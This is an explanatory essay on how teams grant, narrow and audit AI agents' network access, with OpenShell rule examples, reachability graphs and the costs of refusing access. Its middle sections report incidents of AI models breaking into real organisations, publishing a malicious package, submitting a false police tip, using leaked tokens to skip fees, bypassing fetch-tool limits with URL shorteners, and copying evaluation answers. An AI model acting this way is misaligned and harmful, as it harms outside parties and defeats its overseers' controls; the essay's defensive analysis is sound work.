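The developer with the broken checkout test can name the server she needs because it appears in the error message. A historian who asks an agent to find out why the small breweries in one region closed can't list the pages in advance, because finding them is part of the task. The agent might start with a newspaper article, follow it to a court notice, and end up on a village museum's website. A rule that requires named destinations would block this kind of work, even when it is harmless.

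An agent will often identify the next page it needs before its operator does, so a team might let it write its own access requests. But an agent that has read hidden instructions can produce a convincing reason to visit an attacker's site. The agent's stated reason therefore gives a reviewer something to check but is weak evidence that the access is needed.

One reply is that the requester can justify access by category of site. The historian can explain why she needs newspapers, company registers and court records, and the approver can judge that explanation without seeing any addresses. The approval would cover only reading, and the agent would have to ask before going outside those categories.

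Site categories are useful for describing what an agent needs, but they give little information about possible harm. The cases in Anthropic's October report involved ordinary public pages. One was a police tip form that didn't require a name. Another was a local government's property map, which sent every visitor's browser a settings file containing working access tokens. Claude Mythos 5 used the tokens to query the map's server directly and got public data that was otherwise available only for a fee. An approver who had allowed "government information sites" would have allowed both pages without any reason to worry. A request by category therefore needs separate evidence of what the agent can do on those sites.

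Another reply is a time-limited trial. The historian gets broad access for one afternoon, on a machine with no secrets, while a monitor watches. She can then use the record of where the agent went to support a longer grant. Police powers in the United States work in a similar way. An officer needs only reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, but needs probable cause, a higher standard, to make an arrest. If the stop dispels the suspicion, it has to end. A short trial can start on less evidence than a permanent grant, provided that it ends unless it produces more evidence.

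Access granted for a trial may outlast it if the proxy stores the original approval. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which Massacci reprints, addresses this by requiring a system to update such stored decisions whenever permission changes. A trial on the live internet also exposes outsiders to the agent as soon as it starts. An agent that only reads newspapers poses them little risk, but if it submits forms or looks for security flaws, the team should run the trial on copies of the sites first.

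### Refusals that cannot be taken back

An approver can reverse a refusal later but can't take back what an agent has already sent. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026, built a classifier to monitor them, and then resumed most of them. The pause was reversible because the company could end it whenever it chose.

Reversing a refusal doesn't recover the lost time, though, and some requests are worthless a day later. Massacci's most extreme example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019. On his reading of the preliminary accident report, the pilots tried to take control from the plane's stall-prevention software, which denied the override nine seconds later. He adds that organisations following a US government catalogue of security controls must choose whether a system should fail open or closed, but the catalogue has no guidance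 on how to choose. A team whose agents operate live systems has to make the same choice.

A more common problem is that nobody records the work lost when access is refused. An incident produces a report with dates and a list of what went wrong. A refused request may leave only a line in a ticketing system, and a researcher who expects a refusal and never asks leaves no record. When a team reviews its policy, it can count the incidents but not the abandoned projects, so it underestimates how much work the policy prevents.

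Some drawbacks of the rule become visible when an organisation applies it to itself. Since October 2026, Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards reliably catch the behaviours it reported. It has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Developers use public tests of web search to compare models, and these tests run on the live internet by default. Anthropic has therefore given up some of its ability to compare Claude with its rivals, which it evidently considers acceptable for now.

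A team can record more of the downsides of refusing access if it dates each refusal and makes someone responsible for it. The approver writes down what he refused and why, and the requester adds what she did instead and how long it took. The refusal expires after, say, a month, and someone has to decide again using that record. The team can also ask its researchers once a quarter which requests they didn't bother to make. Their answers will be guesses, and some will be self-serving, but without them the review can draw only on incidents.

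## What a grant of network access covers

Approval for an agent to connect has to be turned into rules, and "internet access" is too vague to be one. A usable grant names the destination, whether the agent may only read there or also send, the program that makes the connection, and the credentials it can use. It also specifies the data the agent can reach, the task, how long the access lasts, and an owner who is responsible for the access and removes it. If a request leaves one of these out, the agent usually gets the broadest version.

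### One request, narrowed

Suppose the developer in the checkout example writes, "The coding agent needs internet access to fix the payment test." If the team grants this request as written, any program in the sandbox can send anything to any server until somebody turns the access off. Each row of the table adds one restriction to those above it.

| Restriction added | What it removes | What it leaves |
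|---|---|---|
| Destination: the package registry, the payment test service and GitHub's programming interface | Unknown upload sites, the customer database | Anything those three services accept, including uploads |
| Method: download packages, create test charges, read one repository and open issues in it | Publishing a package, pushing code to a stranger's repository | Secrets hidden in a web address or in the text of an issue |
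| Program: the package manager, the test runner and GitHub's command-line tool, each for its own host | Connections from any other program | Whatever those three programs do at the agent's command |
| Credentials: a test payment key and a token for one repository | Real charges, changes to other repositories | Misuse within that repository |
| Data: invented orders, no personal keys on the machine | Leaks of customer records and the developer's logins | Leaks of the shop's source code |
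| Task: this repair only | Use of the same connections for other jobs | Anything the agent does during the repair |
| Duration: until she merges the fix, or Friday at the latest | Access that everyone has forgotten next month | Everything before Friday |
| Owner: the developer, by name | Entries that nobody can explain | All the technical risks above |

Restricting an agent to read-only methods stops it from changing things on a server, but the agent can still send out a secret in the address of a request. The risk depends on who can see the data that arrives. The registry's operator might find a stolen password in its logs, but anyone can read one posted in an issue on a public repository. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com gives access to everything on it, including content that users post, and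 that agents could leak data through it.

An agent can leak only the data it can read, which a network rule doesn't specify. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write only to the working directory by default but can read almost the whole computer, including the files where developers keep cloud passwords and login keys. A developer who approves a new domain therefore also makes it possible for the agent to send those files there, unless she has blocked it from reading them.

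Another prompt in Claude Code can grant far more access than it seems to. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The developer might agree so that the command can reach one blocked host, but the sandbox then no longer limits which hosts the command can reach. Organisations can turn this option off.

A grant can also last longer than it appears to. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox, a destination that an operator approves during a run stays approved across restarts until someone removes it from the policy or destroys the sandbox. If a team keeps a sandbox for six months, a quick approval that nobody removes lasts just as long. Tenable's *EXTERNAL TELECOMMUNICATIONS SERVICES* reproduces a NIST control that requires regular reviews, but these may miss an entry without an owner because nobody can tell the reviewer whether it is still needed.

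### How OpenShell writes a rule

An OpenShell rule pairs a list of endpoints, which are hosts and ports, with a list of programs. The proxy allows a connection only when the destination and the calling program both match the same entry. Using the fields in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, the payment part of the narrowed request might look like this, with an invented hostname:

```yaml
network_policies:
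  checkout_payment_test:
    endpoints:
      - host: test.payments.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /v1/charges
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/node
```

POST is the web's usual method for sending data, and `/v1/charges` is the only path on the server that the test needs. The `protocol` line makes the proxy check each web request against the rules. Without that line, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the proxy still checks the endpoint's host, port and program but allows any method and any path.

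The `enforcement` line matters just as much, because under its default, `audit`, the proxy logs a request that breaks the rules and forwards it anyway. NVIDIA recommends starting with `audit` to learn what normal traffic looks like and switching to `enforce` once the rules are right. The full example in the schema reference sets `enforce` for GitHub but omits the line for the npm registry, which it marks `read-only`. Under the documented default, the proxy would log an attempt to publish a package and let it through, though an approver who checked only the words "read-only" would think the rule blocked it.

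Tying a rule to a program works better for some programs than for others. OpenShell stores a fingerprint of the program file on first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes, so the agent can't swap in its own program under an approved name. But the permission also extends to any program that an approved program starts. The rule above also approves `node`, which runs any JavaScript file, including one the agent just wrote. The rule stops a general download tool such as `curl` from contacting the payment service, but it doesn't stop a three-line script run with `node`. For a checkout written in JavaScript there may be no narrower choice of program, so the rule has to rely mostly on its method and path limits.

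A wildcard in a path rule can cover more addresses than a team intends. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* includes a policy that gives an agent full write access to one GitHub repository and lets it only create and edit issues in another. In that guide, an asterisk in a path matches a single segment, the text between two slashes. In the newer schema reference, the asterisk can match across slashes, so a rule for `/issues/*` would also cover deeper addresses such as `/issues/comments/55`. A team should test such a rule with a few requests that ought to fail before relying on it.

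OpenShell can also keep the real key away from the agent. The agent holds a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the key only in requests to the host, port and path bound to that key. If the agent posts the placeholder publicly, nobody can use it. The agent can still make every request that the rules and the key allow, so the developer should also ask for a key with few rights.

The format has no field for the task, an expiry date or an owner. A team has to record those in a ticket or in a comment beside the rule, and a person or an automated process has to delete the rule on the expiry date.

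### Domain rules and request rules

Claude Code's built-in proxy decides by hostname alone. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent accepts rules for either a domain or a specific web address. In GitHub's example, a rule for the domain packages.contoso.corp also admits every subdomain, while a rule for a web address that ends in `/project-1/` admits only that path and the paths below it. If a company keeps all its projects on one server, the domain rule lets an agent that needs only one project reach all of them.

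Domain rules are quick to write and seldom break. They may be enough for a host that does one harmless thing, such as serving public packages, but they are a poor fit for a service like GitHub, where requests to read a file and to delete a repository go to the same host.

Rules about individual requests take more work because someone has to know which methods and paths the task needs, and update them when the service changes. The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic, which exposes its contents to anyone who breaks into the proxy. Decryption fails when the outside server requires a certificate from the program itself. But it lets OpenShell check that the host named inside an encrypted web request matches the approved destination, which blocks the simple form of domain fronting that a hostname check misses. OpenShell does this even for web endpoints with no rules on method or path, unless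 an operator turns decryption off.

Rules about methods and paths don't work for some traffic. For an ordinary database connection, OpenShell can restrict the host, port and program but not the commands, so limits on commands have to come from the database account's permissions. In GraphQL, a query language that many web services use, a lookup and a deletion can go to the same address with the same method. OpenShell has separate GraphQL rules that can allow `createIssue` and deny `deleteRepository`.

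A similar problem arises when agents call outside tools, which many do through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such requests. OpenShell can allow a tool called `search_web` and deny one called `send_email`, but NVIDIA says it can't yet allow or deny a call based on what the agent passes to the tool. An agent that is allowed to search can therefore put anything in the query, including a customer's name.

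### Indirect reach

A permitted service usually has connections of its own. What an agent can contact through such a service, beyond the service itself, is its indirect reach. Suppose the developer's company runs everything her agent needs on internal machines, and the allowlist has five entries, none of them on the internet. An arrow means that one machine can open a connection to another:

```
agent --> test database
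agent --> package mirror --> internet
agent --> name server -----> internet
agent --> tool server -----> internet
agent --> build server ----> package mirror
```

A reviewer can find routes to the internet by marking every service the agent can contact, then every service those can contact, and so on until nothing new turns up. The package mirror, which keeps copies of public packages, connects to the internet to fetch new ones. The name server sends lookups to other name servers, and the tool server runs web searches. The build server has no outside link, but it can use the mirror. Only the test database provides no route to the internet. A reviewer who checked only the five addresses would conclude that the agent has no internet access.

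A package mirror that works as intended only fetches packages for the agent. But a flaw or a careless setting may let the agent use the mirror in other ways, and the agent can then reach everything the mirror can contact. So the approver has to ask both what the service is meant to do for the agent and what the agent could do if it controlled the service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents without direct internet access gained it in July 2026 through an internal package service they were permitted to use, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

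That incident is strong evidence that indirect reach can defeat a rule that looks strict. It involved capable models working on hacking tasks under reduced safeguards, so we can't infer much from it about how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same. The graph of what the agent can reach looks the same in both cases, though, and takes an hour to draw.

Some connections are easy to overlook. GitHub's agent firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or the steps that prepare the environment. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands doesn't contain MCP servers either, and that they run directly on the user's machine. A team could allow no domains in the sandbox and still have an MCP server with an open connection. Anthropic also lists local sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, as a way for an agent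 to gain extra privileges, and a list of domains wouldn't include them.

When the graph shows a route to the internet, the team can often block it at an intermediate machine. An administrator could load the approved packages onto the mirror from another machine and remove the mirror's own internet link. This would close two of the four routes, because the build server reached the internet only through the mirror, but developers would have to wait for someone to add any new package they need. The team could also set the name server to answer only for names on the allowlist, though a wildcard entry would undo much of that restriction. NVIDIA warns that using a wildcard to allow ordinary connections to every name under a domain also allows lookups of those names, which can carry data out.

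The approver should also find out who else uses the service. If several agents can write to one mirror, each can leave files there for the others, so the graph needs arrows in both directions. An agent that has no route out may then get help from one that does.

### Two barriers

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes network controls for higher-risk work, designed so that the compromise of one workload (such as a training run) or one supporting service does not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when nobody is using them. The statement gives no test results, but OpenAI is building automated tests in which its own models attack the boundaries.

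A team can check its graph against this requirement by assuming that the agent fully controls one service, seeing whether it could then reach the internet without permission, and repeating this for every service. The package mirror in the example fails this check. If the team puts a proxy between the mirror and the internet that allows only downloads from the public registry, an agent that takes over the mirror can contact only the registry unless it also defeats the proxy. The same check applies to the sandbox, which fails if escaping it puts the agent on a machine with an open internet connection, since a single failure then gives the agent access.

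A second barrier helps much less if the same fault can defeat both. Let p be the chance that each barrier fails for reasons of its own during a project, and c the chance of a shared fault that defeats both together. Then

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c)p².

If each barrier fails in one project out of a hundred and they share no faults, both fail in one project out of ten thousand. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared fault that defeats both barriers raises this to about eleven in ten thousand. Making one barrier ten times more reliable would then barely help, because nearly all the risk comes from the shared fault.

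Shared faults are common in practice. The mirror and the proxy might run the same vulnerable software or accept the same administrator password, or one person might copy a mistaken rule into both. The formula also understates the defender's risk because it treats the barriers' own failures as unrelated accidents, when an agent that has defeated one barrier can use what it learned on the next.

OpenShell has two barriers of this kind. The first is the proxy, and the second blocks all other network routes out of the sandbox, so a program can't get out by bypassing the proxy. On a virtual machine, for example, the sandbox has no network device at all. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the second barrier depends on a network plugin that enforces the rules. NVIDIA calls the second barrier "an independent barrier" and tells operators to verify that the plugin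 works, because if it doesn't enforce the rules, they have no effect even though they are in the configuration.

Even a working fence protects only against an agent that tries to go around the proxy. If the agent took over the proxy, which has to be able to connect outside, the fence would not limit where the agent could connect. To meet OpenAI's requirement, a team using OpenShell would also need a separate firewall to limit the proxy's connections, preferably under a different administrator's account.

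## Permission to connect and permission to act

Proxies and firewalls limit which servers an agent can contact, but they have much less control over what it does on those servers. For example, Philadelphia's police department runs a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where anyone can read about unsolved homicides and send in a tip. A rule that allows the site lets an agent do both, though an approver who wanted the agent to read the case pages would be unlikely to want it to send in tips.

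An agent with permission to connect to the internet still needs authorisation for each action it takes there. Its task and instructions must cover the action, and on somebody else's site, the owner must permit it too. The agent's user can't give that permission on the owner's behalf.

### A search form, a paid database and a practice form

Suppose the historian who is investigating closed breweries sends her agent to search a county's court archive. The agent has to type a name and submit a form, so an order never to submit forms would end the research. Blocking POST requests doesn't help much either. Many search pages use GET, the usual method for reading, but others use POST and would stop working. Some sites also make changes in response to a GET request, as when a link in an email cancels a subscription. A team could permit the exact path of each search form, but the historian doesn't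 know in advance which archives her agent will visit.

Searching an archive leaves its records unchanged, while submitting a police tip means asking a detective to spend time on it. A person or agent reading the page can usually tell the difference, but a proxy allows or blocks a request based on its hostname, method and path.

An agent can pass every technical check and still lack permission to use paid data. Search Engine Journal describes a case in which an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for internal work. A state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor a token, which works like a temporary password. Claude used one to query the agency's database without paying the usual fee. The server accepted the token, so no access control failed in the ordinary sense.

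The agency's fee for the records is better evidence of what it meant to give away than the token it handed to everyone who opened the page. It presumably issued the tokens to make the dashboard work. The historian can't waive the fee, so her agent should stop and tell her that the records cost money.

Sometimes an agent lacks the user's permission. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Mythos 5 also accepted a data-use agreement on a website to get the data it needed. Accepting terms can commit a user or her employer to conditions that neither has read, and a request to find some figures doesn't obviously authorize an agent to do that.

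In one of Anthropic's evaluations, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form. This happened several times during the evaluation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. The model did roughly what the task described, but a real agency received the form.

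A network rule would have worked well here. The task needed only the server that held the practice copy, so an allowlist containing only that server would have blocked each real submission, and the run would have failed instead. Connection rules are effective when the forbidden actions are all on sites that the task doesn't need. They work poorly for the police website, which has both the useful pages and the tip form.

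### Anthropic's October review

The database, agreement and practice-form cases all come from the review that Anthropic published on October 9, 2026. ITmedia explains that the review began in July with records of cybersecurity tests that were meant to run offline. Anthropic later extended it to search tests on live websites, its own staff's use of Claude, and training environments. It sorts what it found into four categories:

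- Claude exploited a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server. Mythos Preview did this after a university's public analysis tool returned an error.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool.

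The last category is unusual because Anthropic had set the boundary. Some of its fetch tools limit the length of the URLs they accept, partly to block injection attacks, and several models used free URL shorteners to get past the limit. Even if the page is harmless, a model that does this has bypassed a protection its user may be relying on.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given (quoted in Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. The university's tool had failed and the practice form hadn't loaded, and in both cases the model found another way instead of reporting failure.

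The false police tip doesn't fit this pattern, because nothing had blocked the model. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. Its instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and "anything destructive". But they "did not rule out form submissions", as Anthropic admits in a passage quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude wrote to the police that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank.

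Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change this view. If so, the instructions were as much at fault as the model. Like a blocklist, they worked only for harms that someone foresaw. The ban on "anything destructive" might have covered a false tip, but only if the model had considered what a detective would do with it. An instruction to submit only searches would have ruled out the tip even if no one had foreseen it.

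### How serious was the tip?

The tip went to spam and never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, the police unit that would have reviewed it. The department learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, nine days after the company found the submission and 81 days after Claude sent it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic told the police it had ended the automated testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests.

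Anthropic judged the impact of the cases in its review to be minimal and considers them significantly less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. The police objected to the fabrication and the delay, but they don't claim that the tip did any damage, and they found no sign that anyone had entered their systems. They want stronger safeguards so that tests can't affect city systems without the city's knowledge.

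The two assessments are compatible because Anthropic describes the outcome and the police object to the conduct. The outcome depended on a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control, and officials haven't explained why the tip went to spam. If Claude had filled in a name and phone number, the same tip might have reached a detective. Teams deciding whether to give an agent access should give more weight to the conduct, since the next website may not have a filter.

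The late discovery makes this more serious. The police hadn't noticed the tip, and if Anthropic hadn't searched its old transcripts, probably nobody would have known that an AI model wrote it. Operators can't count on outsiders' complaints to reveal an agent's unauthorised actions.

### Connected by mistake

In the October cases, the models generally had internet access because their work required it. The incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30 happened in tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. An evaluation partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look.

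Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six in which it had broken into the systems of real organisations. Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
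- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so that it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

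Opus 4.7 assumed the real company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the company from the exercise network. Open's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* describes the general problem: "an agent can mistake ability for permission". An open connection is poor evidence of permission because networks are often more open than their owners intend.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Claude kept calling its surroundings a simulation, so Anthropic inferred that Claude believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It now attributes the behaviour to two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies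 carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on its task even when this could cause harm.

The change is based partly on resampling experiments. Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, altered the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. When the evidence made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The experiments also cast doubt on the most encouraging result from July, the internal research model's decision to stop its attack. When Anthropic restarted that model, it continued attacking in most of the new runs, so the original decision may have been luck.

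Anthropic also found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, bringing the total to seven runs. The July search had missed the transcripts, and Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as severe.

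### Connected on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute's test, reported on August 4, is stronger evidence that permission to connect and permission to act need separate controls, because the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model reportedly took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic, it ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is usual in tests of what a model can do.

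The testers intended the model to have internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain those actions. A better firewall would have helped only if they had known in advance which sites the model needed. That is hard to predict when the test is meant to find out how a capable attacker behaves on the open internet.

The test doesn't show how an ordinary coding agent would behave. Commercial models have safeguards that the tested model lacked, and few users tell an agent to break into anything. Anthropic also found Mythos 5 to be an outlier among its models on tests of the faults behind the July incidents. The October cases are a better guide to ordinary work because many began with tasks such as finding data or filling in a form, but nobody has published how often such cases occur.

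### Why the rates can't be compared

Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 incident to see whether other models would do the same. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Source | Result | What it counts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July review | 6 of 141,006 runs | Break-ins at real organisations | Several models; connected by mistake where break-ins occurred |
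| UK AI Security Institute, August | 10 of 122 runs | Runs with any unsanctioned action | Mythos 5; connected on purpose |
| Anthropic, September replication | About 80% and about 30% | Willingness to take a severely harmful action | Mythos 5 and two newer models; simulated internet |

The July figure is about one run in 23,500, and the British figure is about one in twelve. The almost two-thousandfold difference is meaningless as a measure of how much deliberate access increases unauthorised actions. The 141,006 runs in the July review are those in which Claude *could* have obtained access, and many may never have had an open connection. If only a thousand of them had one, the July rate would be six in a thousand. Anthropic's July review also counted only break-ins, while the British institute counted any unsanctioned action. The fourth incident shows that the July search was incomplete.

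The replication rates are high partly because Anthropic designed the scenario to provoke the behaviour. It resembles an incident that had already gone badly, and the exercise has no solution within its scope, so a model that behaves well has to give up. In every case, the models also correctly said that the environment was simulated before they did anything harmful. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real internet.

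Comparisons within the replication are more reliable because all three models faced the same scenario. The fall from 80% to 30% is good evidence that the newer models behave better in that situation, though 30% is still too high to rely on the model's behavior alone. A team would need to measure the rate for its own agents on its own tasks, with its own tools and the connections it plans to allow.

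### Orders and descriptions

Anthropic advises writing "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The difference matters when the agent does have access. If an agent has been told it has no internet access and then opens what looks like a real website, it can conclude either that the claim was wrong or that the website is fake.

A model can reasonably conclude at first that the website is fake. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that it has internet access despite being told otherwise. It then opens a page that is ten times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of a real connection rise from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%, so a careful reasoner would still bet on the simulation. After two more independent signs of the same strength, the odds are 1,000:99, or about 91%.

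A false claim can therefore excuse a model's early mistakes, but not a mistake the model persists in despite hours of contrary evidence. Anthropic's view changed in roughly this way between July and September. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Early in its run, Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation.

If a prompt tells an agent not to access the internet, that instruction still applies when a misconfigured firewall leaves a connection open. But a model that mistakes the real internet for a replica could conclude that the instruction doesn't apply. Naming the permitted targets avoids this problem, because "Attack only the machine called target-1" rules out every other machine, real or simulated. Anthropic wants each prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries for this kind of reason.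 It thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet in the misconfigured tests if the prompts had explained what was in scope.

The historian could give her agent similar instructions: "You may read pages and use search boxes on newspaper, court and company-register sites. Do not submit any other form, accept terms, use a password or token you find, or pay for anything. If you can't finish within these limits, stop and tell me what is missing." The first sentence allows a few actions, and the second would have prohibited submitting the tip, accepting the data-use agreement and using the agency's token. The last gives the agent an acceptable way to fail, which the October cases suggest is as important as the limits themselves.

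### What instructions can't guarantee

There is some evidence that statements about permission change what models do. When Anthropic resampled the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. That supports stating the scope, but only indirectly supports the advice about wording. The August guidance has no figures comparing an instruction with a claim, so the case for that advice rests mainly on the reasoning above. Following it adds only a few words to a prompt, so it doesn't need much more support.

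A model can also misapply an instruction it is trying to follow. In another of the October cases, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form but stop before the final submission. The model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page to appear first. The instruction was clear, and stronger wording wouldn't have corrected the model's mistake about how the website worked. A browser tool that held back the last click until a person approved it would have prevented the submission whatever the model expected.

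Some models may cross a boundary they have understood. Anthropic's new tests include a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. This appears to be the scenario in which Mythos 5 acted harmfully about 80% of the time. If the prompt did state the scope, the instruction failed to restrain the model in most runs. Attackers can also undermine instructions through prompt injection, by planting text on a web page that tells the agent its limits have changed.

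The practical course is to write the instruction and then assume the agent will sometimes break it. For each forbidden action, the team asks what else would stop it. The historian's agent can't pay for records if it has no card, and it can't log in to her accounts from a machine that doesn't hold her passwords. It could still submit a tip form, because that requires only a browser and an open connection. If only the prompt prevents an action, the approver should judge the access request as though the agent might take that action.

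An agent that is told to give up also needs a way to end its task. In the January incident, according to Anthropic's summary, Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Before relying on such an instruction, a team should run the agent on an impossible task and check that the run ends when the agent reports failure.

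## What denial costs research and engineering teams

Even when an agent is right to stop at a blocked connection, someone's work is left unfinished. A developer may be left with a failing test, or a laboratory's training may be paused for weeks. These losses have different causes, and a fix for one often doesn't help with another.

### Failures, poorer answers and delays

A task fails outright when nothing inside the sandbox can replace the missing connection. These failures are the easiest loss to count because each failed run leaves a log entry.

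Poorer answers are harder to notice, as when an agent writes code from memory because it can't open the manual.

Waiting for approval can take far longer than the approval itself, because agents often discover blocked hosts one at a time. If a repair needs four hosts and each request waits half a working day, the repair takes two extra working days, even if the approver spends only four minutes on the requests. Asking the agent to list every refusal at the end helps a little, but the agent often can't discover the second host until it has reached the first.

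Someone also has to maintain the allowlists and package mirrors. If a mirror runs a week behind the public registry, every agent that uses it gets security fixes a week late. A mirror saves time overall when nw > U, where n is the number of access requests it prevents each month, w is the hours each request would have wasted, and U is the monthly hours of upkeep. With eight hours of upkeep and half an hour lost per request, it has to prevent more than 16 requests a month, and a team of three may never make that many.

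The last problem mostly affects laboratories. If customers will use a model on the live web but the laboratory tests it only on stored pages, the tests may miss ways it fails on real sites.

### Scores with and without the web

The cleanest way to measure what an agent loses offline is to give the same model the same questions, tools and time, and change only its internet access. Published scores seldom isolate internet access this well. Laboratories often report scores with and without tools, but the tools usually include both search and code execution, so the difference in scores reflects the effect of both.

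*ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's 2025 safety report on a product that browses the web for its users, shows another difficulty. OpenAI tested the agent on SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short-answer factual questions, and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts. The agent can always browse, so its scores can't show how it would do offline. Comparing it with a different model that has no web access would mix the effect of the web with other differences between the models. Both tests also cover facts that somebody can look up, which is where a connection should help most, so a large gain on them would be little evidence of how much access helps with fixing a checkout.

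A team measuring the effect of denying an agent internet access should count wrong answers as well as right ones, as OpenAI does. For example, two agents without web access might each answer 50 out of 100 questions correctly, but one gets the other 50 wrong, while the other gets five wrong and leaves 45 blank. Their accuracy is identical, but users can see which questions the second agent left blank and look them up, whereas the first agent's 50 wrong answers look just like its right ones.

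Internet access can also inflate a score. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a test sandbox and copied evaluation answers from GitHub. If a model does this in the online half of a comparison between online and offline performance, part of the apparent benefit of web access comes from cheating. Removing the pages that contain the answers fixes this, but that is much easier in a stored copy of the web than on the live web.

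A team can get a more useful number by rerunning its own old tasks with and without the connection, though a small difference may be due to chance. Suppose an agent completes 34 of 40 tasks with live access and 30 with a cache. If five tasks succeeded only with live access and one only with the cache, that is weak evidence that the cache is worse, because six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time.

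### Two tasks, four kinds of access

How well a substitute can replace internet access depends on the task. Agents often do tasks like moving a developer's shop to the new major version of its payment library, or reviewing the past year's research on brewery closures for a historian.

| Access | Upgrading the library | Reviewing recent research |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Agent edits code from memory but can't install or test the new version | Agent summarises what the model learned in training and may invent references |
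| Package mirror | Agent installs the new version and runs the tests | No benefit |
| Cached web | Agent reads the upgrade guide but can't install anything | Agent finds older, widely copied papers and misses many of the newest |
| Live internet | Agent can also get today's releases and use the payment company's test service | Agent can also find the newest papers, though paywalls remain |

For the upgrade, the mirror provides most of the benefit of internet access. The downloaded package usually contains the library's code and often a list of changes, so the agent can work out how to use the new functions and run the tests to check its understanding. OpenAI uses this arrangement in ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's sandbox blocks general internet access from code but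 lets the package managers pip and npm fetch packages through OpenAI's own registry proxies. A separate download tool can fetch files from selected public addresses.

The mirror has a few predictable gaps. Some packages download files from another server during installation, and the sandbox blocks those downloads. A security fix released this morning may not be on the mirror yet. The mirror also can't process a test payment, though the developer could use a mock service if it behaves like the new version of the real one. The cache supplies the upgrade guide, so with both the mirror and the cache she lacks little except the payment service, a single host she can request by name.

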